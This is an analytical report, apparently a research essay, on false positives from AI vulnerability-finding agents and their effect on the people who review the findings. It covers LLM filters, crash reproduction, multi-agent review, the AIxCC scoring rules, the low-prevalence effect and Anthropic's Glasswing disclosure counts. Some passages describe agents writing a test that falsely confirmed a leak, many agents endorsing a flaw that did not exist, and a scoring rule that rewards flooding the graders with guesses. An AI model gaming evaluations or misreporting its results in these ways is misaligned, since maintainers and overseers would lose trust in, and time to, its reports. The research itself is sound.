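A third test, on C and C++ code, went much better. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and lost one of 28 real findings. The same model with a single prompt removed only eight false alarms, whether or not the prompt included every file the agent had opened, so the gain came from investigating step by step. Many of these alarms could be checked by searching the files, for example to see whether the program ever uses a certain variable.

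Letting a checker explore the code can also make it worse. With SWE-agent, DeepSeek Chat accepted 145 false alarms that it had correctly dismissed without tools. In many of these cases, it reported a different weakness in the file instead of judging the alarm.

### Adding conventional program analysis

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined language models with conventional program analysis, which uses fixed rules to work out what a program can do. They applied the combination to 433 alarms from the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's reviewers had found that 105 of the alarms were real bugs and 328 were false.

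With a basic prompt, four language models removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms. The best combined method, LLM4PFA, removed 94% to 98%. It uses program analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then uses a language model to check whether they can all hold at once. Depending on the model, it kept 75% to 88% of the 105 real bugs and lost the other 13 to 26.

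Five Tencent employees told the researchers that checking an alarm takes about ten minutes and that a second person checks every alarm the first reviewer rejects, so a false alarm takes 20 minutes. At those rates, reviewing all 433 alarms takes about 127 hours and confirms 105 bugs, or 0.8 an hour. If LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 filtered the alarms first, reviewers would read about 112 in 22 hours and confirm 92 bugs, or 4.2 an hour. Finding the other 13 bugs would take the remaining 105 hours, or about eight hours each. An advertising business may decide that a typical crash isn't worth that much time, though the maintainers of an encryption library might decide otherwise.

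Du and colleagues suggest that the filter, which costs at most 12 cents per alarm, could replace at least one round of human review without making the review less reliable. This is plausible for the second round, because a bug would then be lost only if both the first reader and the filter rejected it. If the filter were used without human review, it would lose about one real bug in seven with the model they recommend for that use. The filter might also do worse in daily use, since the researchers left out alarms whose surrounding code was incomplete. With those included, more than 90% of Tencent's alarms were false.

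A more cautious design rejects an alarm only when the analysis rules out the fault. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code. Eva, a conventional analyser, then determines whether the fault can occur under those conditions. Further checks test whether the small program reaches the suspicious code and allows all the relevant inputs. With GPT-5.5, the system removed 102 of 160 false alarms (64%) and kept all 40 confirmed bugs, raising precision from 20% to 41%.

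Precision after this check was far lower than after LLM4PFA, but the check discarded none of the 40 real bugs. That sample is too small to show that it never will, since a true loss rate of up to about 7% could produce the same result. *VulnSAGE* (2026), another system that combines language models with program analysis, allows a verdict of "uncertain" as well as real or false. A team can send the uncertain findings to a person or put them at the end of the queue, instead of relying on a guess.

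### Checking by running the code

Fuzzing records show that a crash anyone can repeat is strong evidence of a fault, so repeatability is an obvious way to filter findings. This filter can be compared with a model's judgement in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. In one task, the systems had to judge 13 scanner reports, eight of which were valid.

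*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated systems judged 13 reports, five of which were invalid. The systems from Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on finding a crash that matched the report. They gave only one and seven answers, respectively, all correct. They had no way to reject the invalid reports, because failing to find a crash doesn't show that a report is false. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's verdict could answer all 13, and got nine and ten right.

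Team Atlanta, which won the competition, also relied on crashes, and it endorsed two invalid reports because it matched them to crashes. A crash proves that the program has a fault, but not necessarily the one the report describes. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) therefore checks both the crash and its cause. A fresh virtual machine replays each crash, and a report counts only if the crash happens again. A language model then decides whether the claimed defect caused the crash, whether an earlier report covers the same defect, and how severe the defect is.

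Running the code can lose real findings too. One bug in the competition crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran the input once, detected no crash and discarded a valid finding. Other systems lost bugs when they removed duplicates. Five separate memory errors in the same function differed only by line number, and the systems treated them as one.

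### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If one model's verdict is unreliable, asking several may help. Agarwal used teams of AI agents, most of them running on Claude models, to look for faults in seven targets. In the final version of the method, one agent argues that a candidate fault is real while two others try to refute it. Candidates that aren't refuted go to more critics, then a practical test, and then a critic from a different family of models. The agents rejected about 135 of 171 candidates. Agarwal did not measure recall, so it is unknown how many of the rejected candidates were real faults.

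Agarwal made the practical test compulsory after more than 80 agents working on the encryption library OpenSSL endorsed a flaw that did not exist. All ten dedicated reviewers among them agreed that it was real. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which a program responds differently to well-formed and badly formed encrypted messages. An attacker can work out a secret by sending many altered messages and comparing the responses.

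OpenSSL recovers the real key only from the original message, but the agents assumed it would do so from any well-formed message. An altered message that happens to be well formed produces a wrong key, and decryption then fails just as it does for a badly formed message, so the attacker learns nothing. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key gave identical results, so the finding was dropped.

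The 80 endorsements were worth so little because copies of a model can all make the same mistake. Suppose that half of all candidates are real, that reviewers always endorse a real one, and that each reviewer has a 20% chance of endorsing a false one. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reviewers will endorse a false finding about one time in ten million, so a unanimous verdict is close to proof. Now suppose that one false finding in ten involves a mistake that every copy of the model makes, so all ten reviewers endorse it. A finding with unanimous support then has about a 91% chance of being real, and adding reviewers can't raise it. If only one candidate in ten is real, the chance is about 53%.

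Language models share mistakes because they learn from much the same data. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that two models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong, and that errors overlap more among more capable models. Models that judge answers also tend to approve them. In another result Agarwal cites, judges accepted 96% of correct answers but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones.

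Unanimous rejection can also be wrong. Agarwal's agents all dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a library for handling colour in images, on the grounds that an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent look for a smaller trigger. It found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw is now in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Adding a critic from a different model family helps somewhat. In one project, OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that the Claude agents had approved. Across all the projects, though, the critic from another family rejected only about five candidates that had passed the earlier stages.

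### Repeated runs of the same model

Voting among repeated runs has the same weakness. In an early experiment, described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on a piece of the Linux kernel that contained a known vulnerability. Eight runs found it, 66 reported no bug, and 28 reported something false (the published counts add up to 102), so a majority vote would have missed the vulnerability.

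Of the 36 reports, 28 were false, so precision was 22%. The false-positive rate of 28% that people sometimes quote for this result is the share of runs that gave a false report. Repeated runs could still help someone who reads every report. At 8% per run, 28 runs have a 90% chance of finding the bug at least once, and they would also produce about eight false reports. When Heelan gave o3 a much larger piece of code, it found the known bug in only one run of 100. But its other reports included a similar, previously unknown vulnerability, which a filter that required agreement between runs would probably have discarded.

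Heelan gave o3 no tools, so it could only read the code. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes this as typical of 2025 and contrasts it with newer agents, which try something, look at the result and improve on it. By January 2026, Heelan had built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that wrote more than 40 working attacks on a previously unknown flaw in a JavaScript interpreter (*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*). Getting an attack to work tests whether the flaw is real. According to Willison (2026), agents have since reported so many problems in the database PostgreSQL that its 2026 release came two months late.

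Before they report a finding, agents that can execute code can run the kind of test that refuted the OpenSSL flaw. This helps only if the test measures the right thing. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a test for a leak in wolfSSL, but the test picked up a value it had computed itself, so it appeared to confirm the leak without showing that one existed.

### How evaluations price a false finding

Developers tune their checks to whatever an evaluation rewards, and some evaluations do not penalise false findings. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an agent's findings and a description of a known vulnerability, and asks whether acting on the findings would have largely fixed it. The score is the share of known vulnerabilities found, so findings that match no known vulnerability do not lower it. This avoids penalising agents for reporting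 real faults that are not on the list, but an agent that flags far too much can also score well.

A judge is more reliable when it is given the correct answer than when it has to decide whether an unknown finding is real. Liu and Böhme gave their judge the answers when they tested code auditors, and it agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 findings (96%). That rate does not apply to a filter in daily use, which has no answers to check findings against.

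The AI Cyber Challenge did charge for errors. DARPA (2023) said that it wanted to penalise systems for "spamming guesses". The final scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), as the competition is known, multiplies a team's points on each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. A crashing input that failed to reproduce counted as inaccurate, and so did a patch that fixed nothing. Repeats of a genuine crash did not count either way. An input that proved a new vulnerability earned up to two points and a successful patch up to six, with less for later submissions.

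The fourth power makes the rule very forgiving until accuracy is low:

| Accurate share (r) | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |

Suppose two entrants submit only crashing inputs, all early enough for the full two points each if correct. The first sends five, all correct, and scores 10. The second sends 20, of which eight are correct. Its accuracy is 40%, so it keeps 87% of its 16 points and scores 13.9. It could send 28 wrong inputs with its eight correct ones and still outscore the first. With eight correct inputs and no errors, the first wrong guess lowers its score by only about 0.002 points, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.02 points on average.

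A human reviewer would rank the two entrants differently on yield. At 60 minutes for each real finding and 30 for each false one, the careful entrant's list would take five hours to review and give one real finding an hour, while the other list would take 14 hours and give 0.57. The competition could be lenient about wrong submissions because computers tested them, so they took up machine time but no reviewer time.

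The accuracy penalty, though mild, moved Theori from second place to third. Theori lost 16.3 points to it, more than any other team, and finished with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues found that only 31.7% of Theori's patches were correct, and that most of the incorrect ones came in bursts on one or two challenges.

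## How do false alarms change the people who review findings?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer takes a fixed time to check each finding and always judges it correctly. Real reviewers make mistakes, and experiments on searches for rare things suggest that people miss a larger share of the harmful items when most of what they examine is harmless.

### Why people miss rare things

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers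 looking out for hazards.

When a person reviews a tool's findings, the prevalence of real problems among them is the tool's precision. About 5% of the reports curl received in early 2025 described a real vulnerability, so its team was also looking for rare targets.

The best evidence from people at work comes from breast cancer screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were slightly less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but that difference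 could be chance.

The six readers knew that the second session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. But radiologists would probably take more care with mammograms that seem to come from real patients, which would have made the difference in results smaller.

Misses may become even more common when targets are extremely rare. In an airport-security game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

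People may miss more targets because they have become worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they have started to demand more evidence before calling something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than reported, because small studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

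The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people do the opposite and include more borderline cases in a category as clear ones become rare. Both could happen in triage. A reviewer who runs a reproducer learns at once whether the fault is real, but one who decides whether an odd behaviour counts as a vulnerability may never learn whether they were right. The experiments used images and simple categories, so they don't show which effect is stronger among people who review bug reports.

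Other causes of misses in laboratory tasks may also apply only in part to reviewing findings. Some misses are slips by people who answer too quickly, and they can catch the mistake if they get a chance to correct it. Such slips are less likely when someone spends an hour on a report. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to lapses of attention, which could easily affect a reviewer skimming the twentieth long report of the day.

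The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing responses and searching in pairs. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low base rate tend to make the same errors, so combining their answers doesn't cancel the errors out. At Tencent, the second reviewer checks only the alarms that the first one rejected, and real bugs are even rarer among those. If the first reviewer wrongly rejected ten of the 105 real bugs, the second would have to find those ten among 338 alarms, about 3% of the total.

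### Alarms that people stop answering

People who work with unreliable alarms can become slower to respond or stop responding, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites estimates of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which need no action. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of alarms in a children's hospital needed action and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

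These figures don't prove that false alarms made the nurses slow, because nurses with that many alarms are also busy. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between clinicians overriding computer warnings because they have too much work and overriding them because they have seen the same warning too often. Hiring more reviewers would help with the workload but might not help with the repetition.

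Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms by keeping the rest of the work the same. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less often and got better at the flying task. Ignoring an unreliable alarm can be a sensible way to use limited attention, even if it means missing some true alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers responded less to systems with more false alarms, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference.

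Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from real air traffic that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They had often acted before the alert because they were already watching the traffic.

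A maintainer who receives a report about old code has usually not been watching that code and must rely on the report to know where to look. A reproducer brings the maintainer closer to the controllers' position by letting them check the claim without trusting whoever made it.

### What happened at Coverity, Google and Facebook

Long before AI agents, companies learned from conventional program-analysis tools how developers respond to false findings. Most of those tools' findings were shorter and quicker to check than an AI agent's report, so the exact limits on how many false findings developers tolerate may not apply to agents.

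Coverity, which sold a tool for finding bugs in code, had learned by 2010 that false positives easily caused trouble when they made up more than 30% of the findings. Developers ignored the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false ones. They also labelled complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The first few findings mattered most, and about three false ones at the start could lead developers to dismiss the tool.

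Some developers confidently rejected real bugs. One insisted that the language allowed code to write past the end of an array. Coverity aimed for a false-positive rate below 20%. It also dropped some checks that found real bugs, because customers could not follow the explanations. Coverity's 30% figure is a vendor's rule of thumb from dealing with customers, and nobody varied the false-positive rate to measure how developers responded.

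Google adopted a stricter limit, allowing up to 10% "effective false positives" among findings shown during code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines these as findings that developers see but take no positive action on. A real fault therefore counts against the tool if the developer doesn't understand it, while a false finding that leads someone to tidy the code does not. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google disables a tool if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

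The 10% limit is a policy, so it does not show the rate at which developers lose interest. Google had reason to be strict, though. It had earlier shown developers findings from a tool called FindBugs during code review, but stopped partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Even correct findings may not lead to fixes. During a week devoted to FindBugs in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 findings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the unfixed findings were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. By Google's later definition, most of them would count as false alarms.

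Better wording can also lead developers to accept more findings. About once a week, somebody complained that one of Google's checks was wrong about a certain function. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when Google rewrote the message to explain the function's unusual rule.

At Facebook, developers' response to findings changed greatly with no apparent change in the false-positive rate. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company first ran an analysis tool called Infer overnight on the whole Android app. Staff assigned 20 to 30 findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none. Facebook then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the findings during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false under either approach.

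Developers said that a finding about old code interrupted other work and might concern code they knew nothing about. During code review, they were already thinking about the code. The overnight test was small and the two sets of findings concerned different code, so the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and relevance. But it shows that precision alone can't predict whether people will act on findings. An AI agent that scans an old open-source project and emails its maintainers is in much the same position as Infer's overnight run.

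### Raising the threshold or giving every report an hour

In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), an open-source maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI. After accepting too many bad reports, the maintainer writes, "My threshold is WAY higher than it used to be", and would now rather push back too hard than accept another false positive. Caruso and colleagues found the same shift in the laboratory, although the maintainer made it deliberately.

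The maintainer works through each report with an AI agent and repeatedly challenges its conclusions. This usually produces a long explanation of why the report is wrong, but occasionally the agent persuades the maintainer that the vulnerability is real. Reports get much more attention once the maintainer can tell that a human is behind them. A correct report from a fully automated agent may therefore get less attention than an equally good one from a person. The account does not include the number of real vulnerabilities missed because of the higher threshold, and a maintainer would rarely find out.

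Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, explains in *Needle problem?* (2026) that Bugcrowd and others built their triage queues so that reviewers would almost never dismiss a real vulnerability. Checking a wrong report takes an hour. Dismissing a real one leaves the bug unfixed and may drive away the person who reported it, and the next person to find the bug may not report it. Reviewers therefore give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still supports this principle but says it depends on plausible wrong reports being rare.

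Ellis relays figures from a talk by Joe Miller that show how much time false alarms can take at Microsoft. Submissions to Microsoft's queue have grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%, but those reports still take at least 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time engineers. When Microsoft received about 1,000 reports a month, a 42% share would have taken about 420 hours.

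### How false findings can lower recall

Low precision costs reviewers time if they check every finding carefully. If they become more sceptical instead, they lose real findings. Suppose that a tool reports a share r of the faults present and that reviewers wrongly dismiss a share m of the real findings. The recall of the tool and its reviewers together is then

combined recall = r × (1 − m)

Suppose a program has 100 faults and reviewers miss real findings at the rates from the mammogram study. Tool A reports 80 of the faults, and half of its findings are real. If reviewers miss 12% of the real ones, they confirm about 70. Tool B reports 95 of the faults, but only 1% of its findings are real. If reviewers miss 30% of the real ones, they confirm about 67, after reading 9,500 findings. Tool B therefore has higher recall than Tool A before review but lower recall after it. Code reviewers may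 have quite different miss rates from radiologists, so the example shows only that the order can reverse.

Reviewer yield, the number of real findings confirmed per hour, can hide this loss. Suppose ten of 100 findings are real and, using the invented times from earlier, a careful reviewer takes 60 minutes to confirm a finding and 30 to reject one. That reviewer confirms all ten in 55 hours, or 0.18 an hour. A reviewer who has lost patience rejects findings after ten minutes, wrongly dismisses three of the real ones, and confirms the other seven in 22.5 hours, or 0.31 an hour. The second reviewer's yield is about 70% higher, but three real faults are missing from the record.

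The tool's measured precision also falls from 10% to 7%, because the impatient reviewer has recorded the three real faults as false positives. Anyone who relies on those records will trust the tool too little and may wrongly dismiss more findings. Coverity described the same cycle among its customers.

### What researchers have measured with AI findings

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI auditor's false findings make its reviewers slower or more likely to dismiss its real ones. The closest field data come from AI agents that comment on proposed code changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 53,000 of these comments and found that developers had acted on 71%. A study it cites found that developers left 60 to 70% of such comments unresolved, so developers' responses vary greatly between settings.

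Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 comments they left unresolved (7%). In the replies that Cynthia and colleagues analysed, the most common reasons for not resolving a comment were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developers had chosen the design on purpose. Nobody recorded whether the other 93% were wrong, unimportant or unread. Developers were more likely to act on comments that included suggested code and less likely to act on long ones. The study did not follow individual developers to see whether a run of wrong comments made them ignore later ones.

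One developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. In the paper's survey, 45% of developers said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not responded to.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how people check an AI agent's work after seeing it fail. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only one of 11 when the agent did another task correctly in between. The samples are small, but an obvious mistake seems to make people more careful only briefly. The study tested defects in the agent's own work, so the result may not apply to people reviewing an agent's findings. They could respond to a mistake by checking the next finding more carefully or by dismissing it more readily.

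### When reviewers can live with noise

False findings do less harm when reviewers expect them and can reject them quickly. The programmer Robert O'Callahan learned as a student that nobody would use an analysis tool with many false positives. But by 2017, he wrote in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, some communities of developers accepted high rates, at least for some kinds of software. Facebook also tolerated more false positives for faults that could expose private data or compromise its security. It sent many of these findings to security specialists, whose job includes sorting them.

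Du and colleagues report that explanations from a language model cut the average time to check an alarm at Tencent from about ten minutes to about three. If that holds for both the first and the second reader, reviewing all 433 alarms would take about 38 hours instead of 127. The automatic filter in their study was even faster, but it discarded some real bugs before anyone saw them. Adding explanations leaves every real bug on the list, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could mislead the reader.

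High precision may make reviewers too trusting. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.5% of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the same reviewers, found that they also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Neither study checked the code for faults, so the later approvals may have been justified.

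Reviewers who get used to accurate findings could also stop checking them closely. That would be risky with a finding like the one from OSS-Scanner whose suggested fix would have created a vulnerability in curl.

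## Where does the queue form when most findings are real?

As the reports to curl improved, its maintainers spent less time rejecting wrong claims and more time assessing and fixing real bugs. The same shift is visible on a larger scale in Anthropic's disclosure programme, because the company publishes a count for each stage from candidate bug to fix.

### Anthropic's counts in May and November

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in their own software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May 22 update, states that progress in software security is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, rather than by finding them.

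The May counts below come from that update and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The last column gives each increase divided by the 23 weeks between the two dates.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models produced candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
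| Firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Anthropic reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 60 |
| Anthropic reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 89 |
| Maintainers responded to | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The models produced candidates more than three times as fast as the firms reviewed them, so the backlog of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At the same pace, the firms would need about three years to clear it even if the models found nothing more. The gap widened in the autumn. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than four weeks later, the totals had risen by nearly 9,000 candidates and a few hundred reviews.

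A second queue has formed between checking and reporting. In May, the firms had confirmed 1,259 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. By November, the difference was 4,147. Some of these findings are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has yet to report. It considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

The third queue forms at the projects. Maintainers had responded to 91% of reports in May but 71% in November. The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, yet the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, patching them all would take almost four years.

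In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were less than 90 days old, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason explained much less by November, when every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, only 39% would have been patched. Unannounced fixes could make the true share higher.

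### What the 94.2% leaves out

The firms' 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix, so Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact. It still uses the firms' verdicts because the maintainers' decisions come much later.

In the May figures, the reviewed findings are far from a random sample. Mythos had rated 27% of its candidates as high or critical severity, but these made up about 90% of the findings that people had assessed. The share of real bugs could still be similar among the unreviewed findings, since most of OSS-Scanner's low-severity findings at curl were real.

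Precision is also much lower if findings must be as severe as the model claims. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe. Echo, a software supply chain company, compared the model's ratings with later ones for 27 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating. One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, a system for managing long-running tasks. Its maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. When reviewers take the most severe findings first, such errors can put minor bugs at the front of the queue.

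Part of the recent rise in the confirmation rate is unexplained. On August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, or 91.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November 2 the reviewed total had risen by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433, which new reviews alone cannot explain. Either some findings counted as reviewed in August were still undecided, or somebody reversed earlier rejections or removed them from the count.

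Anthropic says three other totals fell during October because it found that many of its reported findings duplicated others and stopped counting the duplicates. In early October the company said that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but the November total is 3,225, so roughly a third of those reports seem to have been duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. Each duplicate could describe a real bug, so precision would not reveal the problem, but a maintainer may have had to read it.

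Anthropic's public ledger labels a finding a duplicate only when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that repeats an issue already known elsewhere goes among the 419 withdrawn entries, together with findings withdrawn for other reasons. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, instead interprets the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. It also reports only 217 fixes, because the ledger marks fewer entries as fixed than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard.

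Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a smaller test in which penetration testers assessed 97 severe findings from an early version of OSS-Scanner. Only one was invalid, so precision was 99%. Another 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings. The other 85, or 88% of the total, met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic partly addresses this objection with the ledger, where it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they have not changed. A match proves what Anthropic had written at the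 time, but not that the finding was correct.

### Who can keep up with the fixes?

The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them, as saying that the number rose to about ten a week in 2025, with AI slop making up the increase, and to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, thinks the kernel can cope because its team is large but that other open-source projects need help, according to interview extracts on the link blog skybrian.

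The CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software for running online services, divides the work into scanning, triage, fixing, and getting users to install the fixes, and expects each stage to become blocked in turn. Many projects are stuck at triage. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many computers, has a more developed process and is starting to get stuck on fixes as well.

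Security staff elsewhere describe similar pressure. More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some participants described seeing ten times as many reports as before. They named triage as the main bottleneck and said fixing was not keeping up either. Open-source maintainers in particular said automation had saved them little work. People with a backlog may have been more likely to attend, so the answers do not show how common the problem is.

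Mozilla has kept up much better with Firefox. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos found 271 of them for a single release, and outside reporters submitted only 41. Mozilla built its own system around its fuzzing tools, in which an AI agent looks for a bug in a particular file, writes a test that triggers it and discards claims it cannot reproduce. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla says the work took long days over several months.

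Mozilla also saves time because it generally does not try to establish whether an attacker could use a bug, a question that takes up many of the curl team's hours. If a crash shows certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla rates it as high severity and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. This avoids wrongly dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for fixes. It works less well for faults without a clear symptom, such as a missing permission check.

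Companies also seem to fix bugs faster when they find them in their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the company's figure for its own systems. Those issues may be much smaller than the 629 patched open-source flaws, so comparing the totals is not a fair way to compare speed.

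OpenAI's vulnerability agent, Codex Security, scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days of testing and identified nearly 800 critical and more than 10,000 high-severity issues, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says that maintainers complained of too many poor reports, not too few reports, so the company prioritizes high-confidence findings. That should reduce triage time, but correct findings still need to be fixed.

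### How real reports can reduce fixes

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches. A simple calculation shows why a project might want this even if every report is correct. Suppose a team has H hours a week, assesses each of n reports in a hours and needs f hours to fix each bug. Once there are more reports than the team can fully handle, and it assesses all of them before fixing any, the number of fixes per week is

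fixes = (H − a n) / f

With 40 hours, two hours for an assessment and six for a fix (all invented figures), the results are:

| Correct reports a week | Hours spent assessing | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 |

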